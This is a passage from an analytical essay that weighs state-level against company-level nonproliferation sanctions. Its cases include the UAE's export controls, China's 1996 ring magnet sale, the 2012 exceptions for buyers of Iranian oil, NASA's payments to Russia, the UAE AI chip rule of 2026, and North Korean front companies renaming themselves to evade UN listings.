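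He attributes what followed more to the country's wish for nuclear power. In April 2008 the Emirates made sweeping nonproliferation commitments to reassure foreign reactor suppliers, and in January 2009 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Members of Congress tried to hold up the agreement until they saw evidence that the Emirates had dealt with smuggling to Iran. Supporters of state-level penalties can cite this too, because only a government could want a reactor program enough to set up a licensing office to get one.

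The companies in the Mayrow network eventually faced heavier penalties. In September 2008 the United States put more than 100 companies and people on the Entity List and unsealed criminal charges against sixteen defendants, all based abroad, according to Iran Watch's *Additional U.S. Actions Against Iran's Proliferation Activities* (2008). BIS announced that it had broken up the ring. By then the Emirates had its law, so the outcome doesn't show how much the first company order would have achieved alone. American prosecutors also still needed foreign governments to hand over the defendants.

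### Ring magnets and China's pledge of 1996

Unlike the Emirates, China in 1996 was a large country that did not rely on the United States for its security. That February, American newspapers reported that a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sold about 5,000 ring magnets to the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons program. Ring magnets go into the bearings that hold a centrifuge's spinning rotor in place. Kan's report to Congress traces the case and gives the sale's reported value as $70,000.

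US law allowed a penalty far larger than that sum. The Export-Import Bank finances foreign purchases of American goods, and it would have to stop supporting sales to China if the Secretary of State found that China had willfully helped Pakistan toward a nuclear weapon. At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the bank to pause new financing for China while he decided. The pause hurt American exporters as well as their Chinese customers, and officials considered limiting any penalty to the nuclear corporation.

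On May 10 the State Department announced that it would impose no sanctions. Chinese leaders had told American officials that they had not known about the sale. The next day China's foreign ministry said publicly that China would not assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards, meaning those closed to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The bank resumed normal lending.

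Penalizing a subsidiary could not have produced a promise covering every Chinese company. It is harder to judge how much the promise added, because China already had a similar duty under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in 1992. In October 1996 the press reported, from a leaked CIA document, that the company that sold the magnets had also sold Pakistan a special furnace for an unsafeguarded site. The State Department responded that it had not concluded that China had broken its pledge, but it did not say publicly whether the sale came before or after the pledge. China issued regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997, when it was trying to gain access to American reactors. As in the Emirates, the government quickly stated its intent and changed its law later, when it wanted something from Washington.

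### What Miller's study adds

Two cases cannot show how often such threats work, and counting penalties would understate their success. Suppose Washington warns ten governments. Eight tighten their controls and avoid the penalty, while the other two refuse, are penalized, and still do not change. Counting only the penalties would give a success rate of zero, even though the threat worked on eight of the ten governments.

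*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that American sanctions look ineffective because the states that fear them most never trigger them. To test whether the threat of sanctions kept states from seeking nuclear weapons, Miller compiled a new data set of US nonproliferation sanctions, ran a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, and examined the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programs in detail. The study divides the period at the late 1970s, when the threat became credible because Congress wrote penalties into law and the United States began to apply them regularly.

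Miller finds that since then sanctions have failed to halt existing weapons programs. But they deterred other states from starting programs, which helped reduce the rate at which countries sought the bomb. States that depended most on the United States for trade and security were the easiest to deter. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes still started programs, and they were the ones the United States actually penalized.

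He studies states that want the weapon themselves. Supplier states face a different choice, so his findings apply to them only in part. The selection effect should still hold, because a government that tightens its controls to avoid a penalty won't appear on any list of penalties. Dependence on the United States should also matter, and the Emirates fits that pattern. In one respect, a supplier state should be easier to influence, because a government loses much less by giving up a trader's profits than by giving up a bomb it believes it needs.

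In another respect, stopping smuggling is harder than forgoing a weapon. A leader can forgo a weapon by never starting a program, but stopping smuggling takes trained customs officers, informed judges and a control list, and may still fail. The trade through Dubai was also decades old by 2007, so even if the analogy holds, the trade more closely resembles the weapons programs already under way, which sanctions did not stop, than those that states never began. Miller's results therefore support the claim that a threat can change a dependent government's decisions, but they give little reason to expect that it will stop the sales.

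### Who pays

The usual objection to state-level penalties is that they hurt innocent people and companies, and it applied fully to Country Group C. The group would have slowed ordinary sales to every hospital, airline and oil company in the Emirates because of a few dozen smugglers. It would also have strained an alliance with a country that had hosted American troops since 1991 and was about to receive 80 F-16 fighters from Lockheed Martin in 2004. Such considerations had already led the Bush administration to waive the wider ban on Chinese imports in the NORINCO case.

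The government may also lack the means to do what the penalty demands. In 2009 Emirati officials said one port screened 1,000 shipments a day and picked out five to ten for a closer look. They asked other countries to notify them in advance when licensing sensitive goods for shipment through the Emirates. Dunne found that by late 2011 no European Union member state was doing so regularly. The Emirati government often did not know which licensed goods were on the way, although the exporting governments that blamed it for diversions did.

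Supporters of state-level penalties reply that a threat can work without being carried out. Washington never created Country Group C, so it never harmed hospitals or airlines in the Emirates. In the ring magnet case, American exporters waited about ten weeks. If a penalty would cost the United States $1 billion and nine governments in ten give way beforehand, the threat costs $100 million on average. But when the tenth government refuses, Washington faces the full $1 billion cost and has a strong reason to back down. Governments that expect it to back down will stop giving way, so the argument holds only as long as they believe the threat.

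Governments must also believe that the pressure will end if they comply. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary by Miller for the think tank CNAS, argues that the United States has damaged this belief by punishing Iraq, Libya and Iran after they had limited their nuclear programs. The United States did keep its bargain with the Emirates, sparing the country within weeks of the cabinet's vote. The Emirates still had to pass the draft law and enforce it, but it no longer faced a threat if it didn't.

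## The case for penalties on companies that end when their government acts

A conditional penalty falls on companies, but their government can end it by taking a stated step. In the accelerometer example, the United States could deny American parts to instrument makers in state A until A's government prosecutes the trader. The instrument makers would then have a reason to press their government to prosecute, and the government could present the prosecution as help for its industry rather than as giving in to a foreign demand.

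Whether the government acts depends partly on how much acting would reduce the chance of a penalty. Suppose the penalty would cost A's companies *L* and the step would cost the government *C*. Let *r* be the chance that Washington imposes the penalty if A refuses, and *s* the chance that it does so even if A complies. If the government counts its companies' losses as its own, it should act when (*r* − *s*) × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is $1 billion, *r* is 90 percent and *s* is 10 percent, it should act if the step costs less than $800 million. If A expects Washington to back down, so that *r* is only 20 percent, that limit drops to $100 million. The limit is also $100 million if *r* stays at 90 percent but A expects a penalty even if it complies, so that *s* is 80 percent.

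### The banks that paid for Iranian oil

The United States applied this design on a large scale in 2012. Iran's central bank held accounts abroad to receive payment for the country's oil, and on December 31, 2011, President Obama signed a law penalizing foreign banks that dealt with it. Section 1245 of the law, Congress's *Imposition of Sanctions with Respect to the Financial Sector of Iran*, required the president to bar these banks from opening correspondent accounts in the United States and to close or restrict any they already had. The penalty for oil payments would begin on June 28, 2012.

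A bank could protect itself by refusing the payments, or its government could protect it by getting the country to buy less Iranian crude. If the country had "significantly reduced" its purchases, its banks could keep dealing with Iran's central bank for 180 days, and a further cut would extend that by another 180 days. A South Korean bank's access to dollars therefore depended on how much Iranian oil all of South Korea's refineries bought, which the government could influence more easily than any bank could.

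In March 2012 Secretary of State Hillary Clinton granted ten European Union members and Japan the first exceptions to the Iran oil sanctions. In December, *Statement by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on Iranian Oil Purchases* (Clinton, 2012) put the total at 20 countries and economies, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Katzman (2019), in *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended*, a note for the US Congress, credits the incentive with reducing Iran's exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day to about 1.1 million by the end of 2013.

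The exceptions don't deserve all the credit for the fall in Iran's oil exports, because the EU had stopped buying Iranian oil under its own embargo. The EU had bought nearly 600,000 barrels a day in 2011, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Under sanctions, Iran’s crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015). The same agency puts the total fall from 2011 to 2013 at about 1.3 million barrels a day, so lost sales to the EU can account for less than half of it. A State Department official explained in a briefing published by Scoop that the EU members won their exceptions largely because of the embargo, which they had adopted in January.

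The embargo also reduced sales outside Europe. European insurers covered many of the world's oil tankers, and the EU forbade them to insure cargoes from Iran. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) reports that this forced Asian customers to halt imports temporarily. Japan bought nothing in July and South Korea nothing in August, according to Rhodium Group's *Iran Sanctions*, a review of the 2012 trade data. By the end of the year, each was buying just under 200,000 barrels a day. That was more than a third below Japan's 2011 average and at least a fifth below South Korea's, based on the Energy Information Administration's figures. These lasting cuts are better evidence for the exceptions than the summer halts. The evidence from China is weaker, since its imports in December 2012 matched those of a year before.

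A later episode is a cleaner test of the American penalties because the EU no longer had an embargo when they were restored. President Obama waived the bank penalties in January 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran, and Iran's oil exports soon returned to 2.5 million barrels a day. President Trump restored the penalties in November 2018, with exceptions for eight buyers, and by the end of March 2019 exports were back down to about 1.1 million. American pressure on banks could evidently produce a fall of that size without a European ban. But Taiwan, Greece and Italy had stopped buying altogether although they held exceptions, so fear of the penalty led some buyers to cut more than the exceptions required.

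### Governments that gave no cover

In 2012 the buyers' governments mostly went along. The World Economic Forum's *Do secondary sanctions work?* quotes an assessment that attributes the sanctions' success both to companies' fear of losing the American market and to "foreign governments which gave their companies no cover". A government that wanted to resist could have ordered its banks to keep paying Iran, or promised to make up their losses. The article also reports that most researchers have traditionally considered secondary sanctions ineffective, partly because the losses are rarely large enough to change a country's policy. The oil exceptions required much less than that, since a buyer could stay on good terms with Iran and keep importing its oil as long as it imported less.

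European governments had their own reasons to withhold cover, since they wanted to stop Iran's nuclear program and had banned the oil themselves. Turkey is a better test because it had no such ban. On March 30, 2012, Obama formally determined that the world had enough other oil for the penalties to go ahead, and the same day Turkey signaled that it would cut its purchases. In the White House's *Background Conference Call on Presidential Determination*, officials cited this as progress and said South Korea was also interested in cutting. Many buyers cut their purchases before the deadline. Iran's exports had fallen to 1.6 million barrels a day in April, from 2.3 million a year earlier, according to Rhodium Group's *The Impact of Iran Sanctions Six Months In*.

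The design suited oil better than it would suit accelerometers. Tankers and customs data show roughly how much oil a country imports, and Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and others could replace the missing oil. A government asked to stop its traders from selling missile parts has no comparable figure to demonstrate its efforts. The countries that won exceptions were Iran's customers, and nobody was asking them to control what they sold.

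### Payments to Russia's space agency

The United States had already tried a conditional penalty on a supplier state. In 1993 it invited Russia to join the International Space Station, partly to discourage Russian sales of missile technology, and Russia agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime. NASA paid Russia about $800 million for station work between 1994 and 1998. By then American officials believed that Russian organizations were helping Iran build ballistic missiles, and in 1999 reports appeared that some of these organizations belonged to the Russian space agency.

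Congress responded with the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, which later became INKSNA. Squassoni and Smith (2005), in *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*, explain that section 6 barred US payments connected with the station to the Russian space agency, bodies under its control, or any other part of the Russian government. The president could lift the ban by certifying that Russia's policy was to oppose proliferation to Iran, that it was making a sustained effort to find and prevent transfers, and that neither the space agency nor any body reporting to it had made such a transfer for at least a year. Congress wanted the agency, which was losing the money, to push for export controls inside the Russian government.

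Some evidence suggests that it did. The State Department reported that the agency's head, Yuri Koptev, had introduced significant security controls at many of its organizations. Russia also updated its control lists, and in 2002 gave its export control department power to enforce the rules, though US officials did not attribute these changes directly to the act. But the CIA found that Russian organizations were still supplying ballistic missile goods and know-how to Iran in 2003. Critics noted that the defense and atomic energy ministries, which they accused of similar transfers, would lose nothing under the payment ban. No president had made the certification by late 2008.

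At first the ban had little effect on the United States, because Russia owed NASA free seats on its Soyuz spacecraft under a 1996 agreement. NASA had canceled its own emergency return vehicle, the shuttle *Columbia* had broken up in February 2003, and President Bush had decided to retire the remaining shuttles in 2010. The last of the 11 Soyuz craft covered by the agreement was due back on Earth in April 2006. After that, without paying Russia, NASA could not keep astronauts on the station once the shuttle that brought them had left.

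In November 2005 Congress allowed the payments until 2012, knowing that Russia had not met the conditions. The bill the Senate passed, U.S. Congress' *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (2005), opened by quoting the CIA's finding that Russian supplies had continued. In 2008 NASA asked for more time because a Soyuz took three years to build. Russia went to war with Georgia that August, but Congress still extended the exemption to July 2016, and Bush signed the extension on September 30. Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA’s Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008) notes the common belief that the president could not truthfully have certified Russia's conduct.

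NASA eventually bought 70 seats for $3.9 billion, at prices from about $21 million to $86 million each, according to a NASA inspector general's report quoted by TASS, the Russian state news agency. Congress had meant to withhold payments until Russia changed, but they had grown to almost five times their 1990s total.

The oil law was better designed for this problem. Its penalties on oil payments applied only if the president found that the world had enough other oil, and he had to review that finding every 180 days. He could also waive them for 120 days at a time on national security grounds if he certified that exceptional circumstances had kept the buyer country from cutting its purchases. The space law allowed only narrow exceptions, such as payments to prevent imminent danger to the crew, so when NASA needed Russia, the only practical option was to suspend the condition for the whole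 station.

### Chips for named buyers in the Emirates

The newest version of the design rewards the government but still requires companies to qualify one by one. In 2007, BIS threatened to list the United Arab Emirates among "Destinations of Diversion Concern". On July 10, 2026, it moved the country into Country Group A:5, which receives some of the most generous treatment under US export rules. The new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), allows more American goods to go there without individual licenses.

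This favor is most limited for advanced AI chips. BIS applies its license requirement for the most advanced chips mainly to countries in certain groups, and the Emirates had been in one of them because of missile concerns. Removing them from that group would normally have allowed sales to almost any buyer there without a license, but BIS kept the requirement except when the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

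The list covers three kinds of buyer. Emirati government agencies qualify, including the armed forces, but state-owned corporations and government contractors do not. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, qualify along with their subsidiaries. The only Emirati companies on the list are the AI firms G42 and Core42. Anyone else may apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Approved buyers still face other restrictions. For example, they would need a license to receive chips on behalf of a company headquartered in China, according to the law firm Covington. Press reports overstated the rule when they said it had made such goods license-free for the whole country, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*.

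Unlike the 2007 threat, this arrangement spares other importers. If an approved company diverted chips today, BIS could remove that company without changing the country's status. The drawback is that the Emirati government has less influence over the outcome. Better export controls may help its companies' applications, but nothing the government does will automatically add another company to the list.

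### Who decides that a government has complied

In all three cases American officials had wide discretion to decide whether the other side had done enough. The oil law defined a significant reduction only as one in price or volume "toward a complete cessation" of purchases. When reporters asked for a percentage in March 2012, White House officials said the government decided case by case. Katzman puts the working standard at a cut of about 20 percent in each 180-day period, but Rhodium Group pointed out at the time that the State Department had never published a number or a baseline.

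Whether China had reduced its imports depended on the baseline. In the second half of 2012 they were at least 20 percent lower than a year earlier, but 4 percent higher than in the previous six months. Clinton renewed China's exception that December, citing "additional reductions". Every major buyer ended the year with an exception, so Washington did not have to cut off the banks of an ally or of its largest trading partners. The threat may have worked, but China's renewal suggests that officials also read the standard generously. A vague standard lets the sanctioning state avoid a fight it doesn't want, but a government that notices this will lower its estimate of *r*.

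The Russian certification had the opposite fault. Its terms were fairly precise, but a president would have had to vouch that no organization under the space agency had made a secret transfer in the previous year. A single such transfer would have made the statement false, however hard the Russian government had tried to prevent it.

The Emirates' upgrade looks even less like a judgment on compliance. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS tied it partly to Emirati commitments to protect sensitive US technology. BIS also cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during the US campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Three months earlier, Treasury had penalized a man linked to a Dubai address in the drone parts case. Another government that wanted the same status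 could not tell from this whether to hire more customs inspectors or invest more in the United States.

### Whether the relief is believed

In 2012 buyers of Iranian oil had reason to trust Washington's promise of relief, because it renewed their sanctions exceptions on schedule. In April 2019 the Trump administration gave ten days' notice that the remaining exceptions would end on May 2. Some buyers had expected another 180 days, and several had cut their purchases as asked. The administration now wanted Iran to export no oil, so a government could no longer protect its banks by buying less.

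Indian officials said they would find other suppliers, while China said it would keep buying. China took 30 to 50 percent of Iran's petroleum exports before 2018 and 75 to 95 percent in 2023 and 2024, according to EPRINC's *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*. EPRINC estimates that Iran's export revenue could have reached $45 billion in 2024, up from about $15 billion in 2020. Losing the exception cannot explain all of this, since China had objected to the policy from the start and Washington was reluctant to penalize China's largest banks. But the exception had been the one arrangement that gave China an official reason to buy less. Iran's exports dropped to about 209,000 barrels a day in May 2026, mainly because of a US naval blockade, according to Reuters' *Iranian oil exports fall to lowest level in six years, data shows* (2026).

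The approvals for the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 are also short, expiring on April 6, 2027, less than nine months after the rule took effect. To keep them, the two must become American companies by then or apply again, regardless of what the Emirati government has done about smuggling. Other countries' access to advanced chips has even less formal protection. Covington notes that a worldwide license requirement from January 2025 is still in the regulations, although the Trump administration said that May that it would rescind it. Most countries are free of the requirement only because BIS has chosen not to enforce it.

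## The case against unilateral penalties on either

In almost every case so far, a single state chose the penalty and decided when it would end. Some critics object to that whether the penalty falls on companies or on governments, partly on legal grounds and partly because, they argue, other governments cooperate less with pressure they had no say in.

### How far American law may reach

International law lets a state regulate conduct with which it has a substantial connection, usually because the conduct took place on its territory, was carried out by its nationals, or threatened its security. The law professors Ruys and Ryngaert (2020) apply this rule to American sanctions on foreigners in *Secondary Sanctions: A Weapon Out of Control?* They use "secondary sanctions" in the broad European sense, which includes fines on foreign companies. The European Central Bank funded their research.

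They conclude that the United States may, as a rule, refuse foreigners access to its own market. If the Treasury closes the correspondent account of the bank in state C, the bank loses a privilege that it had no right to keep, unless a treaty gave it one. This holds even though the bank's offense took place abroad. Ports may likewise turn away ships because of how they fished on the high seas. The Arab League's boycott of Israel bars its members from dealing with blacklisted foreign firms, and the United States passed laws to counter the boycott but did not call it a breach of international law.

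Fines, forfeitures and prison sentences go beyond withdrawing a privilege, so they need a stronger connection to the country imposing them. Ruys and Ryngaert find the connections the United States usually relies on too weak. One is American ownership of a foreign company, although international law gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. Another is the American origin of the goods. If the trader in state A buys accelerometers from an American maker and resells them to state B, Ruys and Ryngaert argue that American law should not govern the resale unless the export license came with a promise about the final user, because goods have no nationality once they have left the country. The European Community made a similar objection in 1982, when Washington banned the re-export of American parts to the Soviet Union, and President Reagan lifted the ban that year. The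 same reasoning would apply even more strongly to the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips that were never in the United States.

In the cases with the largest fines, the foreign company's connection to the United States was its use of dollars. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion to settle accusations that it had hidden the names of sanctioned parties in thousands of payments through American banks. Ruys and Ryngaert regard the use of an American bank as incidental to a deal between foreigners, who often have to use dollars because sellers price energy and commodities in them.

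American courts have taken the opposite view. In the 2016 case of Reza Zarrab, a federal judge held that sending money through an American bank exports a service from the United States. The accusations against BNP Paribas fit this view well, since hiding the names would have misled banks in the United States.

The United States could also rely on the rule that a state may punish acts abroad that threaten its security. Ruys and Ryngaert doubt that Iran or Cuba objectively poses such a threat. But they wrote before the present war with Iran, and the rule fits missile parts much better than investment in Cuban tourism. They also accept that a state may be entitled to act against someone who sets up a company purely to evade its sanctions, which would cover many front companies.

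Governments have also protested surprisingly little. President Hollande objected to the size of the BNP Paribas fine but not to American jurisdiction. Customary law depends on what states do and accept, so the lack of protest weakens the legal case against such penalties. Ruys and Ryngaert suggest, however, that governments may have seen the fines as the banks' private problem.

No international court has settled whether secondary sanctions are lawful. The European Community took its complaint about American sanctions on Cuba to the World Trade Organization in 1996, then suspended it after a political deal. Trade agreements contain security exceptions, and state immunity prevents European courts from hearing damages claims against the US government. Governments could settle the matter by treaty for a particular kind of conduct, as they did for bribery. A 1997 convention requires its members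 to establish jurisdiction over the bribery of foreign officials even when only part of the offense took place on their territory. American secondary sanctions usually have no such treaty to support them.

### China, Russia and the Security Council

China and Russia object to unilateral sanctions in general, including those that bind only the sanctioning state's own citizens. They criticized unilateral sanctions in a June 2016 joint declaration on international law, and many developing countries share their view that such sanctions are a form of coercion. On this view, only sanctions adopted by the Security Council are binding.

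Both sides accept part of this, because an American listing does not oblige Turkey or China to do anything. But that doesn't mean the United States must let its own banks deal with a missile supplier. The UN General Assembly has condemned unilateral sanctions, but Ruys and Ryngaert cite research concluding that its resolutions have not created a customary rule against them. China and Russia also benefit from opposition to unilateral sanctions, since each can veto sanctions in the Security Council. *U.S. Sanctions and the Global South* (Custer, 2024), a policy brief from the research lab AidData, describes China's own growing use of economic coercion and the laws it has passed to resist foreign sanctions.

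Custer makes a better practical argument for going through the Council, which is that other countries find it politically and economically easier to withhold cooperation when the Council has not backed a sanction. Iran's history supports her argument. A 1996 American law threatened European and other foreign companies that did business there, but it and other unilateral sanctions had little or no effect on Iran's policies, according to *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Fourth Freedom Forum, which researches sanctions and incentives.

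In 2006 the UN Security Council imposed its own sanctions, with Russian and Chinese support, and the European Union later added stronger ones. In the 2015 nuclear agreement Iran gave up 98 percent of its enriched uranium and shut down two thirds of its centrifuges in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018. When it asked the Council to restore the UN sanctions in 2020, 13 of the 15 members refused. By then, American penalties had sharply cut Iran's oil exports without European help, but Iran had responded by resuming prohibited enrichment.

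The main reply is that the Council often cannot agree, or agrees too late. The General Assembly called for a ban on trade with South Africa in 1962, but the Council imposed no binding sanctions until 1977. By then South Africa had spent three years turning its civilian nuclear program into a weapons program, which went on to produce six devices. The Council acted much faster after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006 and had adopted 20 further resolutions by early 2021, but North Korea kept its weapons. Millar and colleagues blame front companies and lax enforcement in China, which had voted for the sanctions. If the United States had to wait for the Council before listing the trader in state A, the accelerometers could keep arriving for years.

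### The European Union's blocking statute

The European Union adopted a regulation known as the blocking statute in 1996 to protect its companies from American sanctions, after Congress passed sanctions that applied to foreign companies doing business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute covers only the American laws listed in its annex. EU companies must not comply with those laws and must tell the European Commission if the laws affect their interests. They can sue for losses the laws cause, and EU courts must not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. A company that would suffer serious damage by not complying may ask the Commission for permission to comply. By mid-2019 the Commission had received 15 such requests, and it does not publish its answers.

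The statute first proved useful in bargaining. Ruys and Ryngaert think the statute and the threat of a trade case helped persuade Washington to back down in 1997. Successive presidents then suspended the most disputed part of the Cuba law until 2019.

The EU revived the statute in August 2018 to counter the restored sanctions on Iran. This time the United States did not retreat, and large companies mostly obeyed it. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, dropped all but a few of its Iranian customers. The European Investment Bank, whose shareholders are the EU's member states, stopped investing in Iran, apparently to keep its access to American capital. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government holds shares, cut off the phone and internet lines of several Iranian banks in Germany. A Hamburg court ordered it to reconnect them because the banks had met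 their obligations, without relying on the statute.

The companies had good reason to fear Washington more than Brussels. Member states, rather than the Commission, must punish violations of the EU's blocking statute, and by May 2020 only one had publicly tried. In 2007 Austria opened a case against the bank BAWAG, which had closed the accounts of 100 Cubans before an American investor took it over. Austria dropped the case after the United States granted an exemption that let the Cubans keep their accounts. A company can also claim that it left Iran for commercial reasons, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, admitted in 2015 that it is not usually possible to prove otherwise. Relying on the statute may even increase a company's US penalty, because OFAC appeared to treat such reliance as an aggravating factor in its notice of one 2019 settlement.

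Ruys and Ryngaert call the statute "a paper tiger", though private lawsuits have given it some force. An Italian court relied on it to stop a bank from dropping an Italian company controlled by Iranian partners.

The EU's blocking statute gives little protection to anyone selling weapons parts. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a defendant could not use it to avoid extradition to the United States for conduct that EU countries also punish, in that case exporting dual-use goods to Iran. Europe's dispute with Washington was mostly over ordinary trade, such as car factories in Iran and hotels in Cuba. European companies' behavior also supports the case for company-level penalties, since most complied with US sanctions even though EU law forbade it. Companies might behave differently if their home government punished compliance more readily than EU members did.

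### What 17 statistical studies found

Statistical studies can help show whether joint sanctions work better than unilateral ones. *Economic Sanctions* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes 17 academic studies published between 2004 and October 2018. The agency's staff chose studies that used rigorous statistics to compare many sanctions at once. Three outside academics reviewed the summary and agreed with its overall findings.

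The studies offered evidence that sanctions did more to change a government's behavior when an international organization such as the UN backed them, and that they worked better on countries that already depended on the United States, for instance for trade or military support. The first finding favors the critics, but the second suggests that Washington can succeed alone against a country that depends on it, as it partly did with the Emirates in 2007 and as Miller found for states considering a weapons program.

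Custer's brief gives reason to think such targets are becoming fewer, since China is now the largest trading partner of more than 70 percent of the world's countries. But buying Chinese goods does not free a country's banks from needing dollars.

The result on international organizations may also overstate how much the organizations themselves contribute. The Security Council tends to agree on sanctions only when the target has few powerful friends, and such a target might have given way to a group of large economies acting without the Council.

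GAO's evidence is less informative about company-level penalties, because the studies focused mainly on sanctions against countries. They measured whether governments changed their behavior, but listing a company may be meant only to make parts harder to get. Officials at Treasury, State and Commerce told GAO that their agencies had not assessed on their own how well sanctions achieve wider policy goals, because the effects of sanctions are hard to separate from other causes and the goals keep changing.

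### Offering help instead

Some critics would rather offer a government something it wants than threaten it. Millar and colleagues describe several governments that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programs in this way. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry in the 1980s. American promises of aid and security, and a wish to escape sanctions and isolation, helped persuade them.

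North Korea shows how such a bargain can fail. In 1994 it agreed to stop producing plutonium and let inspectors return. In exchange, the United States, South Korea and Japan promised fuel oil, two new reactors less suited to making bombs, and a start on diplomatic relations. The plutonium freeze held for eight years. But North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, while the United States delivered oil late and construction of the reactors ran far behind schedule. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors.

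Often the inducement was an end to sanctions, so sanctions had to be imposed first. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to dismantle his weapons programs because he wanted trade and investment from the West. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions in 1999, so the remaining pressure came largely from American sanctions. He also agreed soon after American and British forces had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya. Millar and colleagues therefore want to combine inducements with sanctions, preferably multilateral ones.

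Their cases concern governments that had weapons or wanted them, but a supplier's home government may only need better customs officers. Technical help suits a government that is willing but unable to stop its traders. American help with the Emirates' export law cost little compared with sanctions, but the Emirates passed the law only after Washington's threat, so help alone was probably not enough.

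It is riskier to pay a government that can stop the trade but is unwilling to. Other governments may learn that tolerating smugglers brings an offer of payment, and the money may not achieve its purpose, as happened with NASA's payments to Russia in the 1990s.

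## Do designations survive a change of company name?

The case for company-level penalties depends on a listing still applying after a business's owner moves its staff, suppliers and customers to a new company. If the listing covers only the old name, the argument for state-level penalties is the stronger one.

On paper, UN sanctions on North Korea apply to a listed company's business, whatever its name. According to *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015), a report by the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions, states must freeze whatever a listed company owns or controls, as well as the assets of anyone who works for it or helps it evade the sanctions. A successor that takes over a listed firm's trade should therefore be frozen without a new UN decision. In practice, bank clerks and port officials check names against a list, and a government that wants to freeze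 an unlisted company has to establish the link itself, so it matters how quickly new names are added.

### How a name reaches the UN list

A committee of all 15 Council members manages each list. The 1718 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in October 2006, handles North Korea's, and the Council set up a similar committee for Iran that December. A government or the Council's experts can propose a name for a list.

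The committees decide by consensus. *Sanctions Committees* (2006), a guide by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work, points out that this gives all 15 members a veto, not just the five permanent ones. Any one of them can therefore keep a name off the list.

Under the North Korea committee's guidelines, the chair can circulate a proposal in writing, and it passes if nobody objects within five working days. In urgent cases the period can be as short as two. A member that wants more time can place a hold, normally for up to six months, and can ask for three more in extraordinary circumstances. Adding an alias to an existing entry requires the same agreement. A successor's name could therefore take anywhere from a week to nine months to be added to the list, or never be added.

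When a sanctions committee is deadlocked, the Security Council can still act. United Nations (2023) guidelines for the committee on Haiti let the chair refer an unresolved matter to the Council. Figures in Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) suggest that the Council has done much of the listing on North Korea. Every person and company added to the list in 2017 was added because a Council resolution required it. The committee's separate decisions that June only amended six existing entries.

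### Arms traders and a machine tool maker

In April 2009 the committee listed the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), which was an arms trader despite its name. In May 2012 it listed Green Pine Associated Corporation and recorded that Green Pine had taken over many of KOMID's activities. KOMID's managers did not need to create a successor, because Green Pine had already registered an office in Beijing in 2003.

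The second listing had some effect. China revoked the Beijing office's business license in December 2012, seven months after the committee named Green Pine. But the UN Panel of Experts found that a man with the same name as one of the office's former legal representatives also represented at least two other companies in Beijing, and the Panel was still looking into a possible link in 2015. KOMID had not disappeared either. In January 2015 the United States sanctioned seven North Koreans it tied to KOMID, most of whom reportedly worked abroad.

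The Panel explained that North Korean networks change their shell companies quickly, while the few people who run them stay in place for years. A list of companies is therefore always somewhat out of date.

The case of Korea Ryonha Machinery, North Korea's main maker of computer-controlled machine tools, shows how long it can take to add an alias to a listing. The Council listed Ryonha in January 2013. The company also traded as Millim Technology Company, a name that an office in Beijing had used since 2010. The committee did not recognize Millim as an alias until August 2013. That October, Ryonha's representative in China took part in a trade fair under yet another name. After press reports about the fair, a sales agent began promoting identical machines under the brand KORTEC, which a company in Russia had already used. In January 2015 the Panel asked the committee to add KORTEC, three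 other English names and Millim's Chinese name to Ryonha's entry.

Ryonha's case is stronger evidence of continued advertising than of continued trade. The Panel found machines offered for sale, but it did not report how many the company sold after the listing. Russia told the Panel that KORTEC had stopped working with Ryonha once the Council listed it.

### Ocean Maritime Management

Ocean Maritime Management (OMM) was North Korea's largest shipping company. In July 2013 Panama stopped one of its ships, the *Chong Chon Gang*, on the way home from Cuba and found arms on board. The arms included two MiG-21 fighter jets under thousands of tonnes of sugar, according to Cyprus Mail's *N.Korea shipping firm skirts sanctions by renaming ships*. The committee listed OMM on July 28, 2014.

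At that point OMM controlled 14 active ships. Within 135 days, by December 10, 2014, 13 of them had new registered owners and managers. Most of the new owners were companies with a single ship each, and two other North Korean firms had taken over as managers. OMM's name had almost disappeared from the International Maritime Organization's database. Most of the ships also had new names, including the *Chong Chon Gang*, which had become the *Tong Hung San*.

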